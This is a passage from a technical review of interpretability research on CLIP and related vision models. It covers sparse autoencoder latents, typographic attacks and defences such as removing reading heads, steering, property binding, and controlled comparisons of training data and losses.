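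They conclude that the heavily used latents are reliable and the rest need caution. But the rest include latents for many of the specific concepts that make SAEs attractive, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A yak latent may well respond to yaks, but since another run might not find it, its presence is weak evidence that CLIP represents yaks with a separate unit. Its absence from another run is equally weak evidence that CLIP doesn't represent yaks. Colin and colleagues found that only half of CLIP's latents reappeared in a second run, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to SigLIP 2.

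The training data also influence the dictionary. In the toy example, if every photograph with a dog also contained a car, using one "dog and car" latent would be sparser than using two separate ones, even though the network has separate directions for them. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of image to text embeddings from 5:1 to 1:5, and the numbers of image and text latents changed accordingly. The most active latents stayed much the same, which suggests that they reflect the model. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that SAEs trained on one modality also work on the other, with some loss. Their equally weighted SAE, which was trained on images, failed to explain 0.2% of the variance on images and 2.6% on texts.

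SAE latents can apply beyond the data the SAE was trained on. Templeton and colleagues used only text to train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. One latent responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAE can't have learned that connection from its training data, so the language model must represent the bridge similarly in text and images.

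Some latents are active on so many images that no specific name fits them. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' reverse-weighted SAE, the average latent was active on 17% of images. Latents for narrow subjects must be active on far fewer, so others must be active on far more. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that weak activations mainly help with reconstruction and carry little meaning, which would justify naming latents by their strong activations. But the name then doesn't describe the weaker activations, as is also true for many neurons. Top-k training with a small *k* reduces the problem but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

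That inaccuracy matters because the part an SAE fails to rebuild may contain something the network uses. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the error by splitting neurons instead of learning a new dictionary. It takes the inputs that activate a neuron most and groups them by which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one per group. For example, suppose a neuron has weights of 4 from a fur detector, 3 from a wheel detector and 2 from an edge detector that both groups use. One subunit gets the weights (4, 0, 1) and the other gets (0, 3, 1). The subunits' inputs always add up to the original neuron's input, so the network's output doesn't change.

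Bağcı and colleagues illustrate the method with DINOv2, so we can't yet conclude much from it about CLIP's neurons. Each subunit also belongs to a single neuron, so the method can separate dogs from cars within one neuron, but a feature spread over fifty neurons will still be split into at least fifty subunits.

### Models trained without language

SAEs also find interpretable latents in models that never learned from captions. The residual replacement study annotated latents in DINOv2 and the supervised model as well as in CLIP, and Colin and colleagues' participants understood the supervised ViT-B's latents better than CLIP's. Pach and colleagues applied their SAEs only to CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from image-text pairs. Because they had no model trained without language for comparison, their high scores can't support the claim that language makes a network's units interpretable.

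CLIP could still be unusual in what its latents represent, because training on captions can teach it to connect things that look nothing alike, such as a politician's face and a campaign hat. SAEs trained on ImageNet or MS-COCO are a poor test of this because those datasets contain few examples of such connections.

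## Changing the input or the network: do the units do what their names say?

A unit's name usually describes the images that activate it, but those images don't show whether the network uses the unit. Researchers test this by changing the network and observing the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution to test whether the output depends on it. Steering sets the unit's activation to a chosen value, usually a high one, to test whether the unit can change the output as its name suggests. Ablation can miss an important unit if other units carry the same information, as happened with the MLP neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. Steering can produce activations that no real image would. Both can also change the output just by damaging the network, so a good experiment repeats the change on randomly chosen units for comparison.

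Researchers can also leave the network alone and change the image, which is how the first behavioural test of CLIP's neurons worked.

### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack adds written words to an image to change a model's answer about it. One of the multimodal neurons Goh and colleagues found in RN50x4 responds to waste containers, the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and necklaces. If CLIP relies on neurons like this, writing "trash" on a picture of something else should make it answer "waste container".

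They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. They printed the attack text at the same eight places in every image, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. An attack succeeded if the target class became the classifier's top answer. Images the classifier had already put in that class didn't count.

| Text added | Target class | How the team found the text | Success rate |
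|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | From a neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a neuron | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a neuron | 36.4% |

Without added text, the classifier classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The team had searched for text that worked well, so these rates don't show how often an arbitrary word would succeed.

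The neurons helped the team choose the words for the attacks. According to the paper's contribution notes, however, Alec Radford suggested the attacks after the team had discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, so they weren't predicted from the neurons alone. The attacks' success shows that CLIP's answers depend on text in the image, but it doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

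### Removing the ability to read

To defend CLIP against these attacks, researchers have tried to separate reading from the rest of what the image encoder does. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) first tested how closely the two are connected in ViT-B/32. When the image encoder alone was used to match photographs with pictures of printed class names, it chose the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, where guessing would give 0.1%. It therefore places a written word somewhat near the thing the word describes. But CLIP could also read meaningless strings of letters, matching a picture of a random string to the right text among 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words.

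This suggested that reading might be separable from recognising objects. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection, which keeps the part of an embedding that lies in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. The training rewarded matching photographs with their class names, even when unrelated words were printed on them, and penalised matching writing in images with text. The final version reduced the embedding from 512 to 256 dimensions.

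The projection nearly eliminated the model's ability to read. Accuracy at matching pictures of real words with the corresponding text fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, accuracy at naming the object rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. The training images had computer-generated text, while these were real photographs, so the projection's effect was not limited to the style of text used in training.

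With the projection, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, but accuracy on photographs with words printed on them rose from 33.0% to 40.6%. The printed words therefore lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 24 points before the projection and 10 points after it. The projection removed more than half of this drop, along with some information that CLIP needs to recognise objects.

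### Finding the heads that read

A projection of the embedding doesn't show which parts of the network recognize printed words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. They trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to identify either the object in an image or a word printed on it. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. The increases came from attention, and the MLPs tended to lower both accuracies.

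They therefore looked for attention heads that attend to text. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to patches with text. This score excludes the class token's attention to itself, so a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to text, 0.1 to other patches and 0.6 to the class token scores 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In ViT-B, only a few heads had unusually high scores, all in the second half of the network.

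A head that attends to text may not pass on what the text says, so Hufe and colleagues tested the heads by ablation. They went through them from the highest score down, setting each one's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept the change if it improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. The table below shows the results on images from 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives results from a separate test of recognising words in photographs, with a short list of possible answers.

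| Model | Heads removed | Attacked images | Ordinary images | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

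The eight heads in ViT-B are 5.6% of its total. (For ViT-L, Hufe and colleagues give a share of 10.1%, but they count only 12 heads per layer. It has 16, which makes the share 7.6%.)

The method selects heads whose removal improves accuracy on attacked images, so some improvement was bound to follow. The word-recognition test is better evidence that these heads process written words, because it wasn't used to select them. The test also shows that other heads do this, since the largest model still recognised more than half of the words without the selected heads.

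Hufe and colleagues also varied the selected heads' influence instead of removing it. They set the class token's attention to itself to values from 0 to 1 in these heads. The higher this self-attention, the less a head collects from the patches. The attacks became weaker as self-attention rose and stronger as it fell. The heads also respond to text that nobody added as an attack. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended more to the patches of some ordinary ImageNet pictures than to those of others, and the pictures it attended to more contained watermarks and copyright tags.

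Finding the text with ordinary text-detection software and blurring it was a better defence than removing heads for all five models. It gave accuracies of 68.5% to 80.8% on attacked images and had almost no effect on ordinary ones. Blurring requires an extra step for every image, while the heads need removing only once. But removing them protects only the class token, so a system such as LLaVA, which also uses the patch tokens, may still receive the text.

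Another method, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), trains an extra token to put before each class name and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. In ViT-L, removing heads gave higher accuracy than the prefix on two sets of real photographs (71.0% versus 62.2%, and 76.4% versus 71.8%), but the prefix gave higher accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs (82.8% versus 60.6%). The prefix works without identifying any unit in the image encoder, so a successful defense doesn't by itself show that someone has found the mechanism.

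Larger encoders are not reliably more resistant to added text. Without a defence, it lowered accuracy by 27 points in ViT-B, 37 in ViT-G and 23 in ViT-bigG. These are all OpenCLIP models, and the result may not apply to newer encoders such as SigLIP 2, which was trained on different data with additional objectives. Fine-tuning for a specialised task doesn't remove the weakness. In a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L adapted to skin lesions, printed labels reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing reading heads raised it to 81.4%.

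### Steering with sparse autoencoder latents

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervened on SAE latents in ViT-B/32. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the residual stream. To steer a latent, they set its activation to a fixed value at every token, then compared the image embedding with 5,000 words. If *P*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability of word *v* for image *i* before steering, and *P̃*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability afterwards, the latent's "steerability" is in effect:

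$$S=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

A latent that moves all the probability to one new word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over *n* new words scores about 1/*n*. Joseph and colleagues called a latent steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words or fewer.

They report that typically 10% to 15% of latents in the deeper layers are steerable. Of 12,000 latents sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved practically all the probability to one word. A "dragon" latent did this, while an "apache" latent spread the probability over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

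The result for layer 11 is weaker causal evidence than it seems. Joseph and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last, and only a normalisation and a linear map come between it and the embedding. If steering adds a very large multiple of one direction to the class token there, the embedding depends almost entirely on that direction. The test then mostly measures which words lie near the latent's direction, much as comparing the direction with text embeddings would. It doesn't show that CLIP uses the latent on real images. The score also ignores whether the words are related, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would get about 0.5.

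The comparison with neurons has a similar problem. In samples of a quarter of the units, steering with latents gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering with neurons to about 50. But the "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates, and the sample contained only 192 of them, so there was about one word for every four coordinates, compared with about one for every 22 latents. The SAE offers more words to steer towards because it has 64 times as many units, not because a typical latent is easier to steer.

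Ablation on practical tasks provides better evidence. Joseph and colleagues tested gender classification in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the model should not rely on blonde hair, and Waterbirds, where the background can mislead the model. They set to zero the latents that were more active when the misleading property was present, using a selection threshold chosen on separate validation images. The table shows accuracy for the worst group when accuracy for the other groups was allowed to fall by up to four points. Each result is for the best layer and, for latents, the best type of SAE.

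| Units removed | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Random latents | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Selected residual-stream coordinates | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Selected latents | 86.7% (layer 9) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

The selected latents did much better than random ones, so their names have some predictive value. Under a stricter rule that didn't allow this trade-off, the best results were only 81.1% for CelebA and 24.6% for Waterbirds. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs. If so, the gain under the strict rule is six photographs, and that is the best result from many combinations of layer and SAE. The best layers also changed with the rule, from 7 and 8 to 9 for CelebA and from 2 to 5 for Waterbirds, so these results are weak evidence about where in the network either property is easiest to remove.

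Joseph and colleagues also removed 495 latents associated with writing, about 1% of the dictionary. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and improved accuracy on all three sets of attacked photographs, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. They claim state-of-the-art performance, but removing the latents alone beat the learned prefix on only the second set, by one point. Combining the two methods matched or beat the prefix on all three.

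### Matching colours with objects

Interventions can also help explain what CLIP gets wrong. A well-known weakness is binding, or connecting each property with the right object. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often can't tell the correct caption from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Yuksekgonul and colleagues described this as treating captions like a bag of words. If caption embeddings were exactly additive, as Trager and colleagues' work suggests they roughly are, the failure would be unavoidable, because both captions would have the same embedding:

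$$u_0+u_{\text{orange}}+u_{\text{square}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{triangle}}$$

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether the embeddings lack this information, using three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped. It was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on the three sets, close to guessing.

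They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings, one for each kind of object, to predict a property such as its colour. Each combination of object and property appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the classifiers couldn't memorise combinations. In scenes with two objects, they were right for 95% to 99% of test images and 99% to 100% of test captions.

The paper compares these scores with random guessing among all the possible properties, which is right 12% or 25% of the time. A stricter baseline is an embedding that records the two colours in a scene but not which object has which, because guessing between the two would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to behave this way and obtained 66% for images and 85% for text. On the same kind of scene, CLIP's image embeddings scored 96% and its text embeddings 100%. The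 evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain binding information is therefore strong for images and somewhat weaker for text.

How can both embeddings contain the information while their similarity ignores it? They may represent it along different directions. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents which colours and shapes are present, and the other two represent how they go together:

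| | Embedding | Dot product with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.3, 0) | |
| Correct caption | (1, 0, 0.3) | 1 |
| Swapped caption | (1, 0, −0.3) | 1 |

Moving the captions' third coordinate into the second position would change the dot products to 1.09 and 0.91, and CLIP would choose correctly. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear map of the text embeddings to make this kind of correction, using captions with swapped properties as false pairs. They report that the map substantially improved binding on several benchmarks without changing the encoders, which supports the view that much of the problem is misalignment.

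### Is superposition to blame?

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, suggest instead that CLIP confuses properties because its neurons represent several at once. They made 500 images, each containing one to five simple objects that varied across five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units in ViT-L/14's MLPs, they took the 30 images that activated it most and calculated each property's share of all the properties in those images. One unit in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

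These units are the 1,024 outputs of each MLP, not the 4,096 neurons in its hidden layer. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, they have no activation function, so finding several meanings in one unit isn't good evidence of superposition.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then took the 1,000 most selective units and calculated a superposition score for every pair of properties. Pairs with higher scores tended to have embeddings that were closer together and easier to confuse. They describe the correlation as weak, and the score doesn't measure what its name implies. It adds up the two properties' shares over all the units:

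| | Unit 1: circle, square | Unit 2: circle, square | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Shared units | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |

The score is the same whether or not the properties share units. It is high when both properties are common among the units' top images, which could affect the embeddings for other reasons.

The study counts an error when an embedding lies closer to the average for the wrong property, such as "square" instead of "circle". These aren't binding errors either, because a model could make none of them and still confuse which object is orange. The paper nevertheless concludes that superposition is a "key bottleneck" for binding, but it reports no ablation or steering and so provides no causal evidence for this. Koishigarina and colleagues' results also count against superposition as the main explanation, because the image embeddings they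 tested still contained the information that CLIP failed to use when choosing a caption.

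## Training comparisons: is it the language, the data or the loss?

A CLIP ResNet-50 and an ImageNet ResNet-50 have similar architectures, but they were trained on different images and very different amounts of data, with different supervision and a different loss. If only the CLIP network has a Spider-Man neuron, any of these differences could be the reason. To find out which, researchers have to change one and hold the rest fixed.

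### Possible causes and their predictions

Suppose researchers count the multimodal neurons in a CLIP network, change one part of its training and count again. Each possible cause predicts a different result:

| Possible cause | Change to the training | Prediction if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Language supervision | Same web images, no captions | Few multimodal neurons |
| Varied web images | Captions, but only for photographs of everyday objects | Few multimodal neurons |
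| Contrastive loss | Same pairs, but the network predicts the captions | Few multimodal neurons |
| Scale | Fewer pairs or a smaller network | Fewer neurons as the scale falls |
| Architecture | Same training, another type of network | Different numbers in ResNets and vision transformers |

There may be no single main cause. In this invented example, the entries are the share of neurons that are multimodal:

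| | Photographs of objects | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 1% | 2% |
| Images and captions | 2% | 20% |

Captions add 1 point with one set of images and 18 points with the other, so the 20% can't be divided into separate shares for language and images. It is plausible that the effect of captions also depends on the images in CLIP, because captions can teach a network the name "Spider-Man" only if some of the images show him.

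The best-known controlled comparisons measure accuracy, robustness or similarity to people, not the interpretability of units. They are only indirect evidence about interpretability, because two networks can represent the same information but distribute it differently among their neurons. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for interpretability, since Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and how well people understood its latents.

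### Predicting captions instead of matching them

The most direct evidence about the loss is a brief remark by Goh and colleagues about a model that CLIP's developers gave them from earlier experiments. The model had learned to predict text word by word instead of matching images with captions, and Goh and colleagues write that its features "seem pretty similar" to CLIP's.

The remark is reasonable evidence that multimodal neurons don't require a contrastive loss, because a few clear examples would be enough to show this, and people who had spent months looking at such neurons would recognise them. It is poor evidence that the two models had the same number of them, because it includes no counts and the researchers knew which model they were looking at. It does fit the theoretical expectation that both losses can extract the same information from the same pairs.

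Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, 2023) compared the two kinds of training much more carefully, though they measured accuracy. They trained vision transformers on a billion English image-text pairs, either with CLIP's loss or with a text decoder trained to produce the caption. The two versions of ViT-B/16 had almost the same number of parameters (197 million and 192 million), needed about the same computation and were trained on the same number of examples.

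They also tried a mixed version in which, for three quarters of the examples, the decoder saw none of the caption's words and had to predict them all at once. This forces it to rely on the image for every word. An ordinary captioning decoder sees the earlier words of the caption, so after "a dog on a" it can partly guess "beach" without the image.

The table compares the frozen encoders after the researchers trained a new decoder on top of each one.

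| Test | Captioning | Mixed captioning | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Types of food | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Questions about images | 68.2% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Questions that require reading | 62.2% | 62.2% | 56.5% |

The captioning models were still worse at zero-shot classification, as Radford and colleagues had found, but the gap shrank as the models grew. Tschannen and colleagues also report that the captioning models did better on tests where the wrong caption differs only in word order or in which object has which property.

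The most important result here is that training on captioning produced a model that reads better than one trained with the contrastive loss. This suggests that the contrastive loss is not what taught CLIP to read. But a new decoder can combine thousands of neurons, so a model can score well even if no single neuron has a clear meaning.

### Captions or altered copies

SimCLR, an image-only method, also uses a contrastive loss, but its true pairs are two altered versions of the same picture. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues used this similarity to isolate the effect of language in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022). They trained CLIP and SimCLR models on the same images, with the same architecture (a ResNet-50) and the same kinds of image alterations. Some differences remained, such as SimCLR comparing each picture with twice as many false matches.

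They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features for 12 other datasets, including aircraft, birds, food and pets. The table gives the average accuracy. The last column is for models trained with five captions per image, one picked at random each time the image was used. People wrote these captions for MS-COCO, and the captioning model BLIP generated them for the other two datasets.

| Training images | Images only | One original caption | Five captions |
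|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, about 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Flickr (YFCC), 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 58.8% |

Captions helped slightly on MS-COCO and hurt considerably on Flickr. MS-COCO's captions describe the important parts of the picture because the annotators were told to do that. People who post a photograph on Flickr tend to write what the viewer can't see in it. When Santurkar and colleagues kept the Flickr pictures but replaced the captions with one BLIP caption per image, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.8%.

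BLIP had learned from many more image-text pairs, so its captions add information from outside the 100,000 images. Even so, the effect of language supervision depends on what the captions mention and how consistently they mention it.

The amount of data also mattered. On 500,000 Flickr images, CLIP's method reached 58.8% using the original captions, while SimCLR stayed at about 55%. SimCLR gained little from further images in any of the datasets, and Santurkar and colleagues conclude that captions can be worth more than any number of images. Their largest training sets had two million images, far fewer than CLIP used.

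These comparisons don't test whether networks develop neurons for specific people, the kind of neuron CLIP is famous for. MS-COCO annotators had to avoid proper names, and Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, so that "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". A network trained on those captions is unlikely to develop a neuron for one singer, although it might develop one for singers in general.

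### Robustness to drawings and unusual photographs

CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when the test pictures change, for example from photographs to sketches. This robustness is relevant to multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in photographs and drawings. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates its cause.

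Better classifiers usually do better on the changed pictures too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Let β be a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models, which predicts accuracy on the changed pictures from accuracy on ImageNet. The "effective robustness" of a model *f* is how far it exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

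If models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on a changed test set, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these pairs with CLIP's loss and another on the same images with class labels. The CLIP-trained network was no more robust than the classifier. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

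They also replaced the Flickr text with captions such as "A photo of a {label}", which contain the same information as a class label. Accuracy on ImageNet was 50.5% with CLIP's loss and 48.7% with an ordinary classifier's loss. With the real Flickr text, CLIP's loss gave only 31.5%. The content of the text therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice of loss.

A second experiment used 15 million Flickr images that are more varied than ImageNet. CLIP training on all the captions gave 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the changed test sets. Fang and colleagues compared the CLIP model with a network that had no text encoder. They trained this network with SimCLR on the images alone, then trained it to predict ImageNet classes. The labels came from searching the captions for class names, which labelled 11% of the images. The network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, so it was almost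 as accurate as the CLIP model and about as robust.

They conclude that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had found that shrinking a training set at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, and in their own tests, neither prompt wording nor contrastive training on ImageNet images helped. The case is strong, but the CLIP networks they trained were far less accurate than OpenAI's, so the comparison depends on the fitted trend continuing at higher accuracies. The labels in the second experiment also came from captions, so it tested training with very simple language rather than no language.

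This is compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' findings. Captions can raise accuracy on both photographs and sketches exactly as the curve predicts, which leaves effective robustness at zero.

The results suggest that a network learns to treat a photograph and a drawing of the same thing alike because its training images are varied. They don't show that the network has multimodal neurons, which each respond to both, because a classifier can give the same answer using different neurons for the photograph and the drawing.

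### Reading without captions

A multimodal neuron must also respond to written words. If networks learn to recognize these words from captions, an image-only model trained on the same images as CLIP should recognize them poorly.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2's method to train image-only models on two billion images from MetaCLIP's data. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images and their captions. To test each encoder, they froze it, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained the combination to answer questions about images. Four of the 16 question sets are about text and charts in images.

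The image-only models improved steadily from one billion to seven billion parameters, while CLIP stopped improving at about three billion. From five billion up, the image-only models had the higher average score, though CLIP kept a small lead on tests involving writing and charts. That lead disappeared when the largest image-only model trained on eight billion examples instead of two billion. Santurkar and colleagues' claim about "any" number of images therefore doesn't extend to this scale, although the image-only method and the tests also differed from theirs.

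Fan and colleagues suspected that the models learned to read from the writing in web images. They used a vision-language model to pick out images that contain writing (about half the data) and images of charts, tables and documents (1.3%). They then trained two-billion-parameter models on each selection, with the same total number of examples.

| Encoder and training images | All questions | Writing and charts | Charts only | OCRBench |
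|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Image-only, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Image-only, images with writing | 53.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Image-only, charts and documents | 53.7 | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

The model trained on charts and documents beat CLIP on the "writing and charts" average mostly because of charts. That average covers four sets, including "Charts only" and OCRBench, a test of reading text, and CLIP still did better on OCRBench. The comparison also somewhat favours the image-only models, because the CLIP model in the table trained only on the unfiltered images.

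So an encoder trained without captions can learn to represent writing well enough for a language model to read it. But the language model may contribute an important part of this ability. The encoder only has to preserve the shapes of the letters, and Llama can learn during the later training that a certain arrangement of shapes spells "spider". These tests don't measure whether the image encoder itself connects the written word with the animal, as a multimodal neuron does.

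Image-only training could in principle connect a written word with a picture of what it names. DINOv2's method matches part of an image with the whole, as does the self-distillation in SigLIP 2. If a museum poster shows a large spider and the word "SPIDER", one part may contain only the word, and the network then has to match it with a picture of the animal. Captions pair words with pictures of what they name much more often than posters do, so image-only training is probably worse at teaching this connection.

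Fan and colleagues found some indirect evidence that image encoders converge with language. They gave images to each encoder and the images' Wikipedia captions to Llama-3.1, then measured how well the two models agreed about which items are similar. Agreement rose when they replaced DINOv2's training data with web images, rose slightly with model size, and rose most with the number of training examples.

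Their models aren't entirely free of language, though. MetaCLIP's images were chosen by their captions, so people's words influenced which pictures the networks saw.

### Comparisons with people's feelings and brains

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* examines how well a network's features predict the feelings that pictures evoke in people. OpenAI's CLIP did well, but it had trained on hundreds of times as many images as the ImageNet models. For a fairer test, the study used nine vision transformers from the SLIP project, all trained on the same 15 million Flickr images. They come in three sizes, each trained in three ways (SimCLR, CLIP and both together).

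The models trained with language still predicted people's feelings better than those trained on images alone. This is good evidence that captions contribute something, because the images and architecture were the same. The result is also consistent with the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues found. But a prediction from a whole layer doesn't show whether any single neuron represents an emotion. Captions are also probably unusually informative about feelings.

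Similarity to brain activity is less useful for finding what distinguishes CLIP from other networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Many networks shared a set of dimensions, and these best matched human brain activity in functional MRI scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

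If Chen and Bonner are right, a brain-similarity score mostly measures what CLIP has in common with other networks. Two models could score the same even if only one has neurons that respond to politicians and comic-book heroes, because such neurons would hardly affect the score. Their result is also evidence against architecture having a strong effect, at least on the broadest dimensions.

### Image-word neurons in a text-only transformer

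The networks discussed so far all learned from images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a language model that had learned only from text. An earlier project had enabled GPT-J to describe pictures by connecting it to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. That project trained only a single linear layer between the two, using images with captions.

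The researchers first checked whether the linear layer itself translated pictures into words by scoring how well the vocabulary entries nearest to its outputs matched the image. These entries matched no better than those nearest to random vectors, so the translation had to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied each neuron's activation *z* by the effect of a small change in *z* on the score *y* of a noun in the caption:

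$$g=z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation raises the score by 0.2, the neuron gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each high-scoring neuron was then examined to see which words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 is active on the parts of a picture that show horses, and it makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

Schwettmann and colleagues also found that removing up to 6,400 random neurons hardly changed the probability of the chosen noun, while removing the same number of high-scoring neurons lowered it by 80% on average. Some drop was inevitable, because the score estimates each neuron's effect on that same noun. In a test on 12 kinds of object, the high-scoring neurons' active regions matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons did, which is better evidence that these neurons detect particular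 things.

These neurons link a picture to the words a language model is about to generate, so they are multimodal in a different sense from CLIP's. But the experiment shows that a network can have neurons linking images with words even if it was trained without a contrastive loss and its image and text parts were never trained together.

It also supports an assumption of Goh and colleagues' "inverse grounding" account, that training on text produces topic features. A plausible explanation of the horse neuron is that it already responded to text about horses in GPT-J, and the linear layer learned to activate it from pictures. The account's next step, in which the image encoder develops matching features, needs separate evidence because BEIT was never trained on text.

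### How to test the units themselves

A decisive experiment would train several networks on the same web images and vary only the text and the training objective. One network would match images with their captions, one would predict the captions, and one would use no text. A fourth would match images with captions in which general terms replace names, as in Conceptual Captions. If captions matter because they contain names, the fourth network should have neurons for categories such as singers and politicians but few for particular people. Repeating the training on object photographs would test the effect of the images. Each version would need several runs, because chance affects which neurons a network develops.

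The test pictures should show each concept as a photograph, a drawing and a written word, a combination ImageNet can't provide. A neuron would count as multimodal if it responded to new examples of all three forms of a concept and not to unrelated pictures, a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the neuron means. People could then try to predict the responses of randomly chosen neurons without knowing which network they came from. The researchers should also compare sparse-autoencoder latents, because the networks might represent the same concepts but spread them over different numbers of neurons.

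To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76% and 66%, researchers would need to classify about 320 neurons from each network, many more than the 50 on which Goh and colleagues based their 76%.

Researchers could start with existing models. The SLIP models differ in supervision but share the same images and architecture, and so do Fan and colleagues' models, at a much larger scale. The SLIP models would take fewer resources to examine, but 15 million images may be too few for a network to develop neurons that respond to particular people. If the SLIP models had no such neurons, language could still have an effect in a network trained on 400 million pairs.
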